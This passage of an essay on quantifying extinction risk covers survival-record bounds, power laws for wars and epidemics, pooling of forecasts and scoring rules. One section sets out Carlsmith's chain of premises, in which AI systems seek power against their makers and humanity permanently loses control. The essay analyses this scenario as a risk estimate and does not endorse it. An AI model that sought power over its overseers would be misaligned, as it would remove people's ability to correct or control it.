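Researchers can at least test question formats on risks whose frequency is known, such as being killed by lightning or a falling fridge. Karger mentioned an experiment on low probabilities, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats had produced more accurate answers than others. The experiment had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people at that point, and Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up.

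## Estimates calculated from records and causal models

Researchers can avoid the trouble with percentages and odds by calculating a probability from a record of past events, or from a model of how a disaster would unfold, instead of asking people for one. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed 67 published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* and found that 45 percent of their sources still relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Calculations also contain judgments, but a reader can usually find them and see how changing them affects the result.

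### The survival record

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be surprising if natural causes often wiped out species like ours. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including causes nobody has thought of.

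They assume a constant extinction rate, μ. The chance of surviving t years is then

e^(−μt).

If the chance of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival drops to 1 in 870,000.

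Over the 24 years to 2050, these ceilings come to 0.17, 0.028 and 0.0028 percent. The sample value of 0.3 percent is above all of them. Someone who accepts both that value and the middle ceiling must attribute more than nine-tenths of the extinction risk to human activity.

If the rate were 1 in 87,000, the chance of such a long record would be one in ten. That doesn't mean there is a one in ten chance that the rate is that high, so a person who started out nearly certain of a high rate could still believe in one. But other evidence also points to a low rate. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Volcanoes are harder to reconcile with a low rate. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 1.1 million years, but another is that they happen every 17,000 years, which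 is close to the loosest upper bound on the extinction rate. Such eruptions evidently don't have to kill everyone, since archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after a huge one 74,000 years ago.

The method works only for dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. The record contains almost no years with nuclear weapons and none with advanced AI. Even natural dangers may have grown, since a disease that would once have killed only one isolated group can now travel by plane. The ceilings still help a little with these dangers, because anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions have made the danger at least 14 times as great, or 870 times on the strictest ceiling.

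### Observers and survivors

Nobody could look back on a history in which humanity had died out. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. Their example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and kills everyone in 90 percent of cases. Among 1,000 inhabited planets, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still had inhabitants, 9 percent would have had an eruption, so the survivors' records would make eruptions look 5.5 times rarer than they are. If eruptions always killed everyone, the records would contain none, however common they were.

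Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether this undermines their ceilings. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long record of survival. The researchers modelled the development of science in several ways. In the simplest model, science arises through a chance event that could happen at any time. The ceilings then rise by less than a factor of two, because a species that survived a high extinction rate would usually have developed science early and would find only a short record. The ceilings fail if science takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years. The researchers consider this implausible, partly because some Africans were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe.

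Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the ceilings need no correction even then. Earth has been through many periods, and the fact that life survived them all is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Suppose a planet's record shows 9 eruptions in 100 periods, none of them fatal. If the chance of an eruption in each period is P, and people survive 10 percent of eruptions, the chance of exactly that sequence is

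P^9 × (1 − P)^91 × 0.1^9.

The last factor, which measures how lucky the survivors were, is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect which value fits best. The best fit is P = 9 percent, the observed frequency, and 50 percent fits worse by a factor of about 10^17. The same reasoning applies to the human record. The chance that humans survive for 200,000 years and have science by then is the chance that they survive, times the chance that survivors have science by then. Only the chance of survival depends on the extinction rate, so the original comparison of rates is still valid.

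Thomas seems to be right, though he relies on an assumption that philosophers dispute. He holds that a human and a Martian who know the same facts about Earth's history should draw the same conclusion about its dangers, even though only the Martian could have watched humanity die out.

Beard and colleagues also discuss the doomsday argument, which uses humanity's age differently, by treating the present as a random moment in human history. On that assumption, there is a 2.5 percent chance that we are in the last fortieth of that history, with fewer than about 5,100 years left. Other versions give a 20 percent chance that humanity won't survive the next century. Beard and colleagues rate such arguments very low for rigour, but think they can give people a starting belief to revise as they look at evidence.

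### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Wars and epidemics are common enough to count, so researchers can fit a curve to their death tolls and extend it to disasters that have never happened. Many use a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls by the same factor each time the toll grows tenfold:

P(deaths > x) = (x / m)^(−α),

where m is the smallest death toll the law covers. The lower the exponent α, the more common huge events are. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, asks readers to imagine that Americans' heights followed a power law with the usual average of 1.7 metres. Most people would be tiny, and a few would be as tall as skyscrapers.

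*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives exponents for three databases of wars that come to 0.54, 0.63 and 0.64 in this formula. If wars follow the formula from 1,000 deaths upwards, the chance that one such war kills at least a tenth of humanity (820 million people, or 820,000 times the minimum) is 820,000^(−0.54), or about 1 in 1,600. If one such war starts every two years, there will be 12 by 2050, and the chance that at least one of them kills that many people is about 0.77 percent.

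| Exponent α | A war kills 10% of humanity | A war kills 100% | 10% dead by 2050 | 100% dead by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 5,400 | 0.77% | 0.22% |
| 0.64 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 27,000 | 0.20% | 0.045% |

Raising the exponent by 0.1, the gap between two of the databases, divides the estimated probability of mass death by about four and that of extinction by about five. The effect grows as the estimates extend further beyond the data, and extinction would take nearly 500 times the roughly 17 million battle deaths of the Second World War. Clauset warns that the uncertainty is greatest for the largest wars because there are so few of them.

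His own forecasts vary just as much. Futurism reported that he expected "humanity's doomsday" in 383 to 11,489 years, with a median of 1,339, but the forecast was for a war with a billion battle deaths, which would be mass death rather than extinction. If we treat these figures as average waiting times, the chance of such a war by 2050 is 0.2 to 6 percent.

The power law also treats the step from killing a tenth of humanity to killing everyone like any other tenfold increase in deaths. With the exponents above, about one in four of the wars that kill a tenth of humanity would kill everyone, whereas the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war imply 1 in 54. The formula doesn't account for people who might survive in bunkers or on remote islands. It also gives each war a 1 in 19,000 chance of killing 82 billion people, about ten times the world's population.

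Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, avoid this absurdity in their study of 565 conflicts. They make the world's population, H, the maximum and stretch each death toll Y into a new number Z, which is roughly

Z = −H × ln(1 − Y/H).

Z is almost the same as Y for small wars but grows without limit as Y approaches H, so they can fit the tail to Z instead. In the example with α = 0.54, this leaves the chance that a war kills a tenth of humanity at about 1 in 1,600, but lowers the chance that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people to 1 in 23,000. About 1 in 14 of the wars that cause mass death would then cause extinction, or 1 in 23 with α = 0.64. The 1 in 18 from the sample values lies between these only by coincidence. The logarithm is a convenient way to keep deaths from exceeding the maximum, and doesn't account for how hard the last survivors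 would be to kill.

Researchers disagree about whether a power law fits epidemics. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) found such extreme death tolls in 2,500 years of pandemics that the average appeared to be infinite. This happens when the exponent α is 1 or less, because a few very large events then dominate the total however many events there are. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) fits the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal curve, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law's. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) adds that the fitted exponent rises when researchers look only at larger epidemics, as it would if the curve were log-normal. A higher exponent could greatly lower the estimated risk of the largest epidemics. An epidemic with 8.2 billion deaths would be 10 times rarer than one with 82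 million if the exponent were 0.5, but 1,000 times rarer if it were 1.5.

Using any such curve also means assuming that the future will resemble the past. Beard and colleagues say that old records may understate the danger of pandemics because of air travel, megacities and factory farming, or overstate it because of better laboratory safety. A short record can also miss a rare event altogether, although counting near misses would help. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 percent chance of striking each year, a century of records has a 67 percent chance of containing no strike.

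### Chains of steps

AI has never caused anything close to mass death, so there is no record of smaller AI catastrophes to extrapolate from. The usual alternative is to break a possible catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) uses this method to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes.

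| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
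| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by just ten percentage points would make the product 12 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks such chains tend to produce estimates that are too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each and arrived at about 2 percent, but Trump won. If Trump survived the first three stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances at each of the next three should have been well above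 50 percent. People find it hard to imagine being surprised several times and to adjust their later estimates properly. They are also reluctant to write 98 percent for a step, even when they believe it, and multiplying a few overly cautious numbers makes the result too low. A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome.

Multiplying six correct conditional probabilities gives the correct product, and without the chain people may be persuaded by a vivid story and forget how many things have to happen for it to come true. The bias can also make the risk look too high. Someone who lists everything that has to go right for humanity to keep control of AI, and multiplies those probabilities, may get a very low chance of safety. A forecaster can multiply the steps to disaster, multiply the steps to safety, and also estimate the outcome directly. If the answers imply very different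 risks, at least some of the inputs are wrong.

Estimates can also still disagree when there is better evidence about the steps. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on enhanced influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that the infection spreads, but one result was more than ten million times the other. Martin Hellman multiplied figures for four steps to estimate the chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 leads to nuclear war. He acknowledged choosing his evidence so as not to seem alarmist.

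Safety engineers use fault trees when a failure can happen in more than one way. They start from the failure and work backwards, joining causes with "and" where all of them have to happen and with "or" where any one is enough. A Bayesian network can also represent causes that influence each other, such as a war that makes a laboratory accident more likely. Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks as more rigorous than fault trees, but had not found one applied directly to existential risk. When evidence is scarce, the results depend heavily on the probabilities the modeller starts with.

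### From mass death to extinction

Carlsmith's chain of premises doesn't end in extinction, so a forecaster would have to add another step to estimate its probability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his premises, treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims, and billions of disempowered people could in principle stay alive.

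In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimate the risk that a biological attack leads to human extinction. They use a power law with an exponent of 0.5, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 71,000. They assume that one attack happens each year and that 10 percent of attacks this deadly would eventually lead to extinction, for instance because society breaks down. This gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 710,000 a year, or 0.0034 percent by 2050. No data support the 10 percent figure, and if it were 1 percent, the estimated risk would be ten times lower.

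Luisa Rodriguez examined this step in 2020. She considered catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of humanity, the worst of which would leave about 800,000 people alive. She thought it unlikely that all the survivors would die in the following decades, because they would be scattered among many groups and could live for a while on stored food and goods, and only a few groups would need to learn to feed themselves. Her reasoning supports a low conditional probability of extinction after disasters that kill people once and then stop. It applies much less to an engineered disease that keeps spreading or an AI that is trying to kill the survivors. Survivors might also take a very long time to rebuild, which affects how bad mass death is but not whether it counts as extinction.

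### Asteroid orbits

Asteroid risks are the best suited to calculation because astronomers can observe the asteroids directly. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It could have devastated a city, but it was far too small to cause mass death.

Astronomers calculate the odds that an asteroid will hit Earth by fitting orbits to its observed positions. Measurements are never exact, so many orbits fit. Astronomers follow these orbits forward to the date of the possible impact and calculate what share of them hit Earth, weighting each orbit by how well it fits. NASA's estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed 1 percent in late January 2025, reached 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell to 0.004 percent within a week.

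The rise was correct given the observations available. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If the asteroid's possible positions are spread evenly along a line 1.27 million kilometres long, and Earth is on that line, the chance of impact is 1 percent. If new observations halve the length of the line and Earth is still on it, the chance doubles. At 3.1 percent, the line would have been about 410,000 kilometres long. More observations then shortened it until Earth was outside it. False alarms often follow this pattern, and a well-calibrated 3 percent forecast should fall to almost zero about 97 times in 100.

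The same work has lowered the estimated risk from large asteroids. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list impacts by asteroids at least a kilometre wide as happening about once every 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. But astronomers have now tracked about 95 percent of these asteroids, and Toby Ord puts the chance of an impact in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. This is roughly what we would expect if only the untracked 5 percent still posed a risk.

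Physical models give less certain estimates of what happens after the disaster begins. Scientists can calculate an orbit very precisely and still disagree about how many people would starve after an impact. Researchers who model nuclear war also disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and therefore about whether the resulting cold would kill billions.

### When the argument is wrong

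A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if its argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes 1 in a million, which is nearly all of the reader's total estimate and about a thousand times the report's figure.

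A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers would escape retraction even then. They distinguish three kinds of error. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model can leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction of lithium-7 and got 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The calculation can contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

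One example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which would convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation, because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the analysis's upper limit for the annual risk.

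In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, published after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a gap in the argument for its safety. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, so they can't treat its survival as proof of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom used a method designed to avoid this problem and estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues treat the gap as a proven flaw in a crucial safety argument. But Thomas applies his reasoning about observers to this case as well, and if he is right, the original inference from survival didn't need this correction.

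The formula matters most for very small estimates. If there is a 10 percent chance that the power law for biological attacks is badly wrong, and the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 in that case, the total annual risk rises from 1 in 710,000 to about 1 in 89,000. For larger estimates, the formula can raise or lower the figure. Suppose someone calculates a 0.3 percent chance of extinction and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is wrong. If the risk in that case is 3 percent, the total is 0.84 percent, but if it is 0.01 percent, the total is 0.24 percent.

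P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest number to estimate. A flawed argument that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, so this number should be roughly the probability the reader would have given without the argument. Ord and colleagues illustrate its importance with their main test case, the Large Hadron Collider, a larger accelerator near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. A physicist who had never seen any reason to fear the machine might think 0.15 percent is far too high.

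Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own argument might be flawed, but even if there were a 90 percent chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the report's estimate of 1 in a billion would rise to about 1 in 10 million.

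Independent arguments can reduce the risk of error. The black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider relied on three arguments. First, any black holes would evaporate. Second, stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Third, even stable, neutral ones would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a million. But the arguments rely on some of the same physics, so the real chance is probably higher.

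## Combining estimates that disagree

A figure such as 0.3 percent often summarizes dozens of forecasts, which may differ by a factor of thousands. Someone has to choose a rule for combining them, and that choice alone can change the result twentyfold.

### The spread behind the medians

Grilo examined the individual forecasts from the 2022 tournament and reported them as annual risks. The table below converts these back into risks up to 2100. It combines superforecasters and experts, and its last three columns leave out forecasts of exactly zero.

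| Cause of extinction | Forecasts of exactly zero | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5 of 157 | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% |
| AI | 7 of 163 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 37% |
| Nuclear war | 10 of 161 | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 9 of 159 | 0.00002% | 0.005% | 1% |

For AI, the forecast at the 95th percentile was about 400,000 times the one at the 5th. Even for nuclear war, where people disagreed least, the ratio was more than 5,000. Excluding zeros, forecasts of extinction from any cause ranged from about 1 in 100 billion to 96 percent.

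Superforecasters made all five forecasts of zero for extinction from any cause. Grilo supposes they meant that the risk was astronomically low. A literal zero would be hard to defend, because evidence multiplies a person's odds, so no amount of it could raise them above zero.

The tournament's published confidence intervals can give a false impression of agreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the upper bound for the superforecasters' median extinction forecast was only twice the lower bound. Another reader replied that the interval describes only the median. If many forecasters are close to the middle, a new sample of superforecasters would have a similar median, even if the rest disagreed widely.

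### One group, three answers

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 0.001, 0.03, 0.3, 3 and 20 percent. The median forecast is 0.3 percent, and the arithmetic mean is 4.67 percent.

A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, uses each forecaster's odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecast of 20 percent means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The analyst multiplies the n forecasters' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

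o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = o / (1 + o).

For these five people, o is 0.00234 and p is 0.23 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so many people call this rule "averaging log odds."

With 8.2 billion people alive, the same five forecasts imply about 383 million expected deaths when combined by their mean, 25 million by their median and 19 million by pooled odds. Changing one forecast also affects the three results very differently.

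| Change to the five forecasts | Median | Mean | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 4.67% | 0.23% |
| The highest rises from 20% to 40% | 0.3% | 8.67% | 0.28% |
| The lowest falls from 0.001% to 0.000001% | 0.3% | 4.67% | 0.059% |
| The lowest falls to zero | 0.3% | 4.67% | 0 |
| The analyst leaves out the lowest | 1.65% | 5.83% | 0.91% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried person's estimate, which makes up 86 percent of the total. The pooled odds depend on ratios, so they fall a long way if a sceptic's estimate drops a thousandfold. The median stays the same if either person's estimate becomes more extreme, but it can jump when someone joins or leaves a small group.

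A single zero makes the pooled odds zero, whatever the other four people think. Under the mean, no one person can force the result to zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts this as a disadvantage of the mean, but it looks more like an advantage if the zeros are small numbers that were rounded down. An analyst pooling odds has to drop the zeros, as Grilo did, or replace them. In the example, dropping the zero gives 0.91 percent, while replacing it with 1 in a trillion gives 0.009 percent. The choice matters less in the tournament's larger sample, but replacing its five zeros with the lowest non-zero forecast would still roughly halve the pooled figure.

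Grilo's estimates of the annual risk of extinction from any cause were 0.165 percent using the mean, 0.0287 percent using the median and 0.0136 percent using pooled odds. The highest was 12 times the lowest, and for natural causes the ratio was 179. He correctly points out that the choice of rule for combining estimates matters much less than whether one sides with the optimists or the pessimists, but someone who reads only a single published figure doesn't see either group's estimates.

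Converting forecasts to annual risks before averaging them can change the mean. If one person forecasts 1 percent by 2100 and another 96 percent, their mean is 48.5 percent. If an analyst converts both to annual risks, averages those and converts back, the result is about 80 percent. With an odd number of forecasters, the median is the same either way.

### When each rule is right

Averaging probabilities makes sense if one of the forecasters is right and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30 percent chance of being true for one city and an 80 percent chance for the other, and each meaning is equally likely, the claim has a 55 percent chance of being true.

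The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that averaged probabilities still obey the laws of probability when the events are related. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. Three experts each give 50 percent to a different one and 25 percent to each of the others. Pooling the odds gives each event 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent, while averaging the probabilities gives each a third. An analyst can rescale the pooled figures to total 100 percent, but then the probability of A depends on whether anyone asked about B and C.

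The mean also fits expected-value calculations. Because expected deaths are proportional to the probability, averaging five people's probabilities and then calculating expected deaths gives the same result as averaging their five figures for expected deaths. Neither of the other rules guarantees this.

The usual objection to the mean is that it discards what the sceptics know. One reader of the essay imagines ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins, where nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while pooling the odds gives about 1 in 20 million. Another reader replies with the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people see a long sequence and answer 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19,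 and answers 1 in 10. The outlier is the person to trust in this example, even though the estimates are the same as in the lottery example.

How much weight a tiny probability deserves depends on how the forecaster arrived at it. The essay illustrates this with 20 coin flips. One expert gives every possible sequence about a 1 in a million chance, and another gives one particular sequence a 10 percent chance. The first expert's number is more extreme, but it takes no special knowledge to produce. A forecaster who puts extinction at 1 in a billion could likewise have a strong argument for safety, or could just never have seen a reason to worry.

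Pooled odds have an advantage when new evidence arrives, because the result is the same whether forecasters update before or after pooling. Suppose two forecasters are at 0.1 and 10 percent, and they agree that some new evidence multiplies the odds of extinction by 9. They move to 0.89 and 50 percent, and their new mean is 25 percent. But applying the same evidence to their old mean of 5.05 percent gives 32 percent. The pooled odds give 8.7 percent in either order. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that the logarithmic rule has it, though it lacks the mean's consistency across related events. Defenders of the mean reasonably reply that the evidence also bears on whom to believe. The forecaster at 10 percent thought the evidence more likely to appear, and so deserves more weight once it does. With the weights adjusted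 this way, the mean is 32 percent in either order.

All three rules give an answer somewhere between the lowest and the highest forecast, which is wrong if the forecasters have independent evidence. If two people start at 50 percent and separate discoveries bring each of them down to 25 percent, someone who knows about both discoveries should be at 10 percent. If they both started at 10 percent and rose to 25, the answer is 50 percent. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for two people with a shared starting probability π:

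combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π.

For extinction, the probability that forecasters started from can matter more than their forecasts. Two forecasters who each reach 3 percent from independent evidence have a combined estimate of about 0.1 percent if both started from 50 percent, and 24 percent if both started from 0.3 percent. In practice, forecasters read many of the same arguments, so treating their forecasts as independent would count those arguments more than once. If two forecasters at 3 percent have exactly the same evidence, their combined estimate is still 3 percent.

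### Tests on resolved questions

Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied that the choice of rule is an empirical question, and that the median and the pooled odds have both beaten the mean on Metaculus. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the pooled odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122. Without that weighting, all three did worse, scoring between 0.130 and 0.138. How much weight each forecast got made more difference than the pooling rule.

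So far, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. This is good evidence for combining forecasts, but it doesn't show that the median beats the other rules.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested language models on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about real events. They compared 70 model configurations in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, a weighted average of two weaker forecasters beat the strongest single one, with weights learned from separate training questions. Adding more models didn't reliably help. The method needs resolved questions to learn the weights, and there are none for extinction.

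Some researchers go further and "extremize" the pooled odds, which means multiplying the average log odds by a number greater than 1. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Extremizing pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, which can help if each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. A factor of 1.5 would cut the five forecasters' pooled estimate from 0.23 percent to 0.011 percent. Better scores on questions about elections or wars seem a weak reason to reduce an extinction estimate twentyfold.

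### Checking extinction against mass death

One way to check a pair of estimates without waiting for an outcome is to look at the ratio of extinction risk to mass-death risk, which is about 1 in 18 for the sample pair. The medians in Hadshar imply the following ratios for catastrophes by each date.

| Group and cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, any cause | 1 in 85 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 9 |
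| Superforecasters, AI | 1 in 100 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 6 |
| AI experts, AI | 1 in 18 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 4 |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 1 in 500 | 1 in 183 | 1 in 54 |

The trend for AI makes sense if later systems will be more capable of killing everyone. The trend for nuclear war is harder to explain. Subtracting the 2050 figures from the 2100 figures suggests that about 1 in 34 nuclear catastrophes after 2050 would cause extinction, compared with 1 in 500 before 2030. Larger arsenals could explain some of the increase, but forecasters may also have struggled to choose between numbers such as 0.001 and 0.01 percent.

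The superforecasters' 0.3 percent for extinction by 2050 looks doubtful, because their medians for separate causes fit that total even worse than they fit the one for 2100. AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than disease add up to only 0.041 percent. The organisers didn't ask about pathogens by 2050, but even adding the whole figure for pathogens by 2100 would raise the sum only to 0.053 percent. If that were the total, about 1 catastrophe in 70 would cause extinction, instead of 1 in 13. People who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others too, which makes it less likely that the medians understate the risk because each forecaster feared a different cause.

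The Metaculus forecasts to 2100 in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* give a much higher ratio of near extinction to catastrophe, partly because they count the death of 95 percent of humanity as near extinction. Summed across causes, the ratio was about 1 in 5 in June 2022 and 1 in 3.5 in September 2023, with most of the rise coming from AI. For nuclear war, the ratio fell from 1 in 31 to 1 in 48, because the chance of catastrophe rose while the chance of near extinction stayed the same. It is more likely that different people answered the two questions, which one reader of the forecasts describes as a common source of inconsistency on Metaculus, than that forecasters decided a nuclear war would be more survivable.

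A ratio of medians can also describe nobody's opinion. Consider three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Mass death | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 2 |
| B | 5.4% | 0.054% | 1 in 100 |
| C | 30% | 0.3% | 1 in 100 |
| Median of each column | 5.4% | 0.3% | 1 in 100 |

The medians equal the sample pair, and their ratio is 1 in 18. But two of the three forecasters think the ratio is 1 in 100, and none thinks it is near 1 in 18. An organiser who wants to know how likely forecasters think a catastrophe is to cause extinction should calculate each person's ratio before combining them, or ask each person for it directly.

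### Whom to believe

The commentator Richard Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with numbers like these. He would normally trust an expert consensus, but there isn't one. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent. An outsider can't simply follow the best forecasters either, because short-range accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

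When a decision depends on expected deaths, the best starting point is probably an average of the experts' estimates, weighted by how much one trusts each expert. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.01 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. Someone who trusts them equally should estimate the risk at about 5 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure that the low estimate is better should still estimate it at about 0.5 percent, and would need to be 99.9 percent sure to get down to 0.02 percent. Few non-experts could justify that much confidence in either side of a dispute between specialists.

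This reasoning would be easy to exploit if anyone could raise the average by naming a large number, so the weight given to each estimate has to depend on the reasons for it. In the lottery example, we can give the person who says 1 in 10 almost no weight because we know how lotteries work. We understand extinction much less well, but we can still ask whether a forecaster has an argument that others haven't answered, and whether forecasters who agree have separate arguments or are all relying on the same source.

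An estimate can also depend on what the forecaster expects people to do about the risk. One reader of Hanania's essay points out that some low estimates probably assume that governments will restrict AI. For example, a forecaster might put the risk at 10 percent without regulation and 0.1 percent with it, and be 95 percent sure that regulation is coming. Her overall forecast would be about 0.6 percent. If a government decided not to regulate because of that forecast, the risk would be 10 percent by her own estimate.

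## How far such estimates can be tested

Weather forecasters and superforecasters earn their reputations by making hundreds of forecasts that people can check against events. A forecast of extinction by 2050 can be checked only once, decades from now, and only if humanity survives. This makes it harder to decide whose forecasts to believe.

### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other number she uses. A good forecaster also needs resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting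 Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists calibration and resolution as the key components of the Brier score.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes the chance of an event is q but reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. Under a rule based on the plain difference between forecast and outcome, anyone who thought an event less likely than not would instead do best by reporting zero, so nearly everyone would forecast that extinction is impossible.

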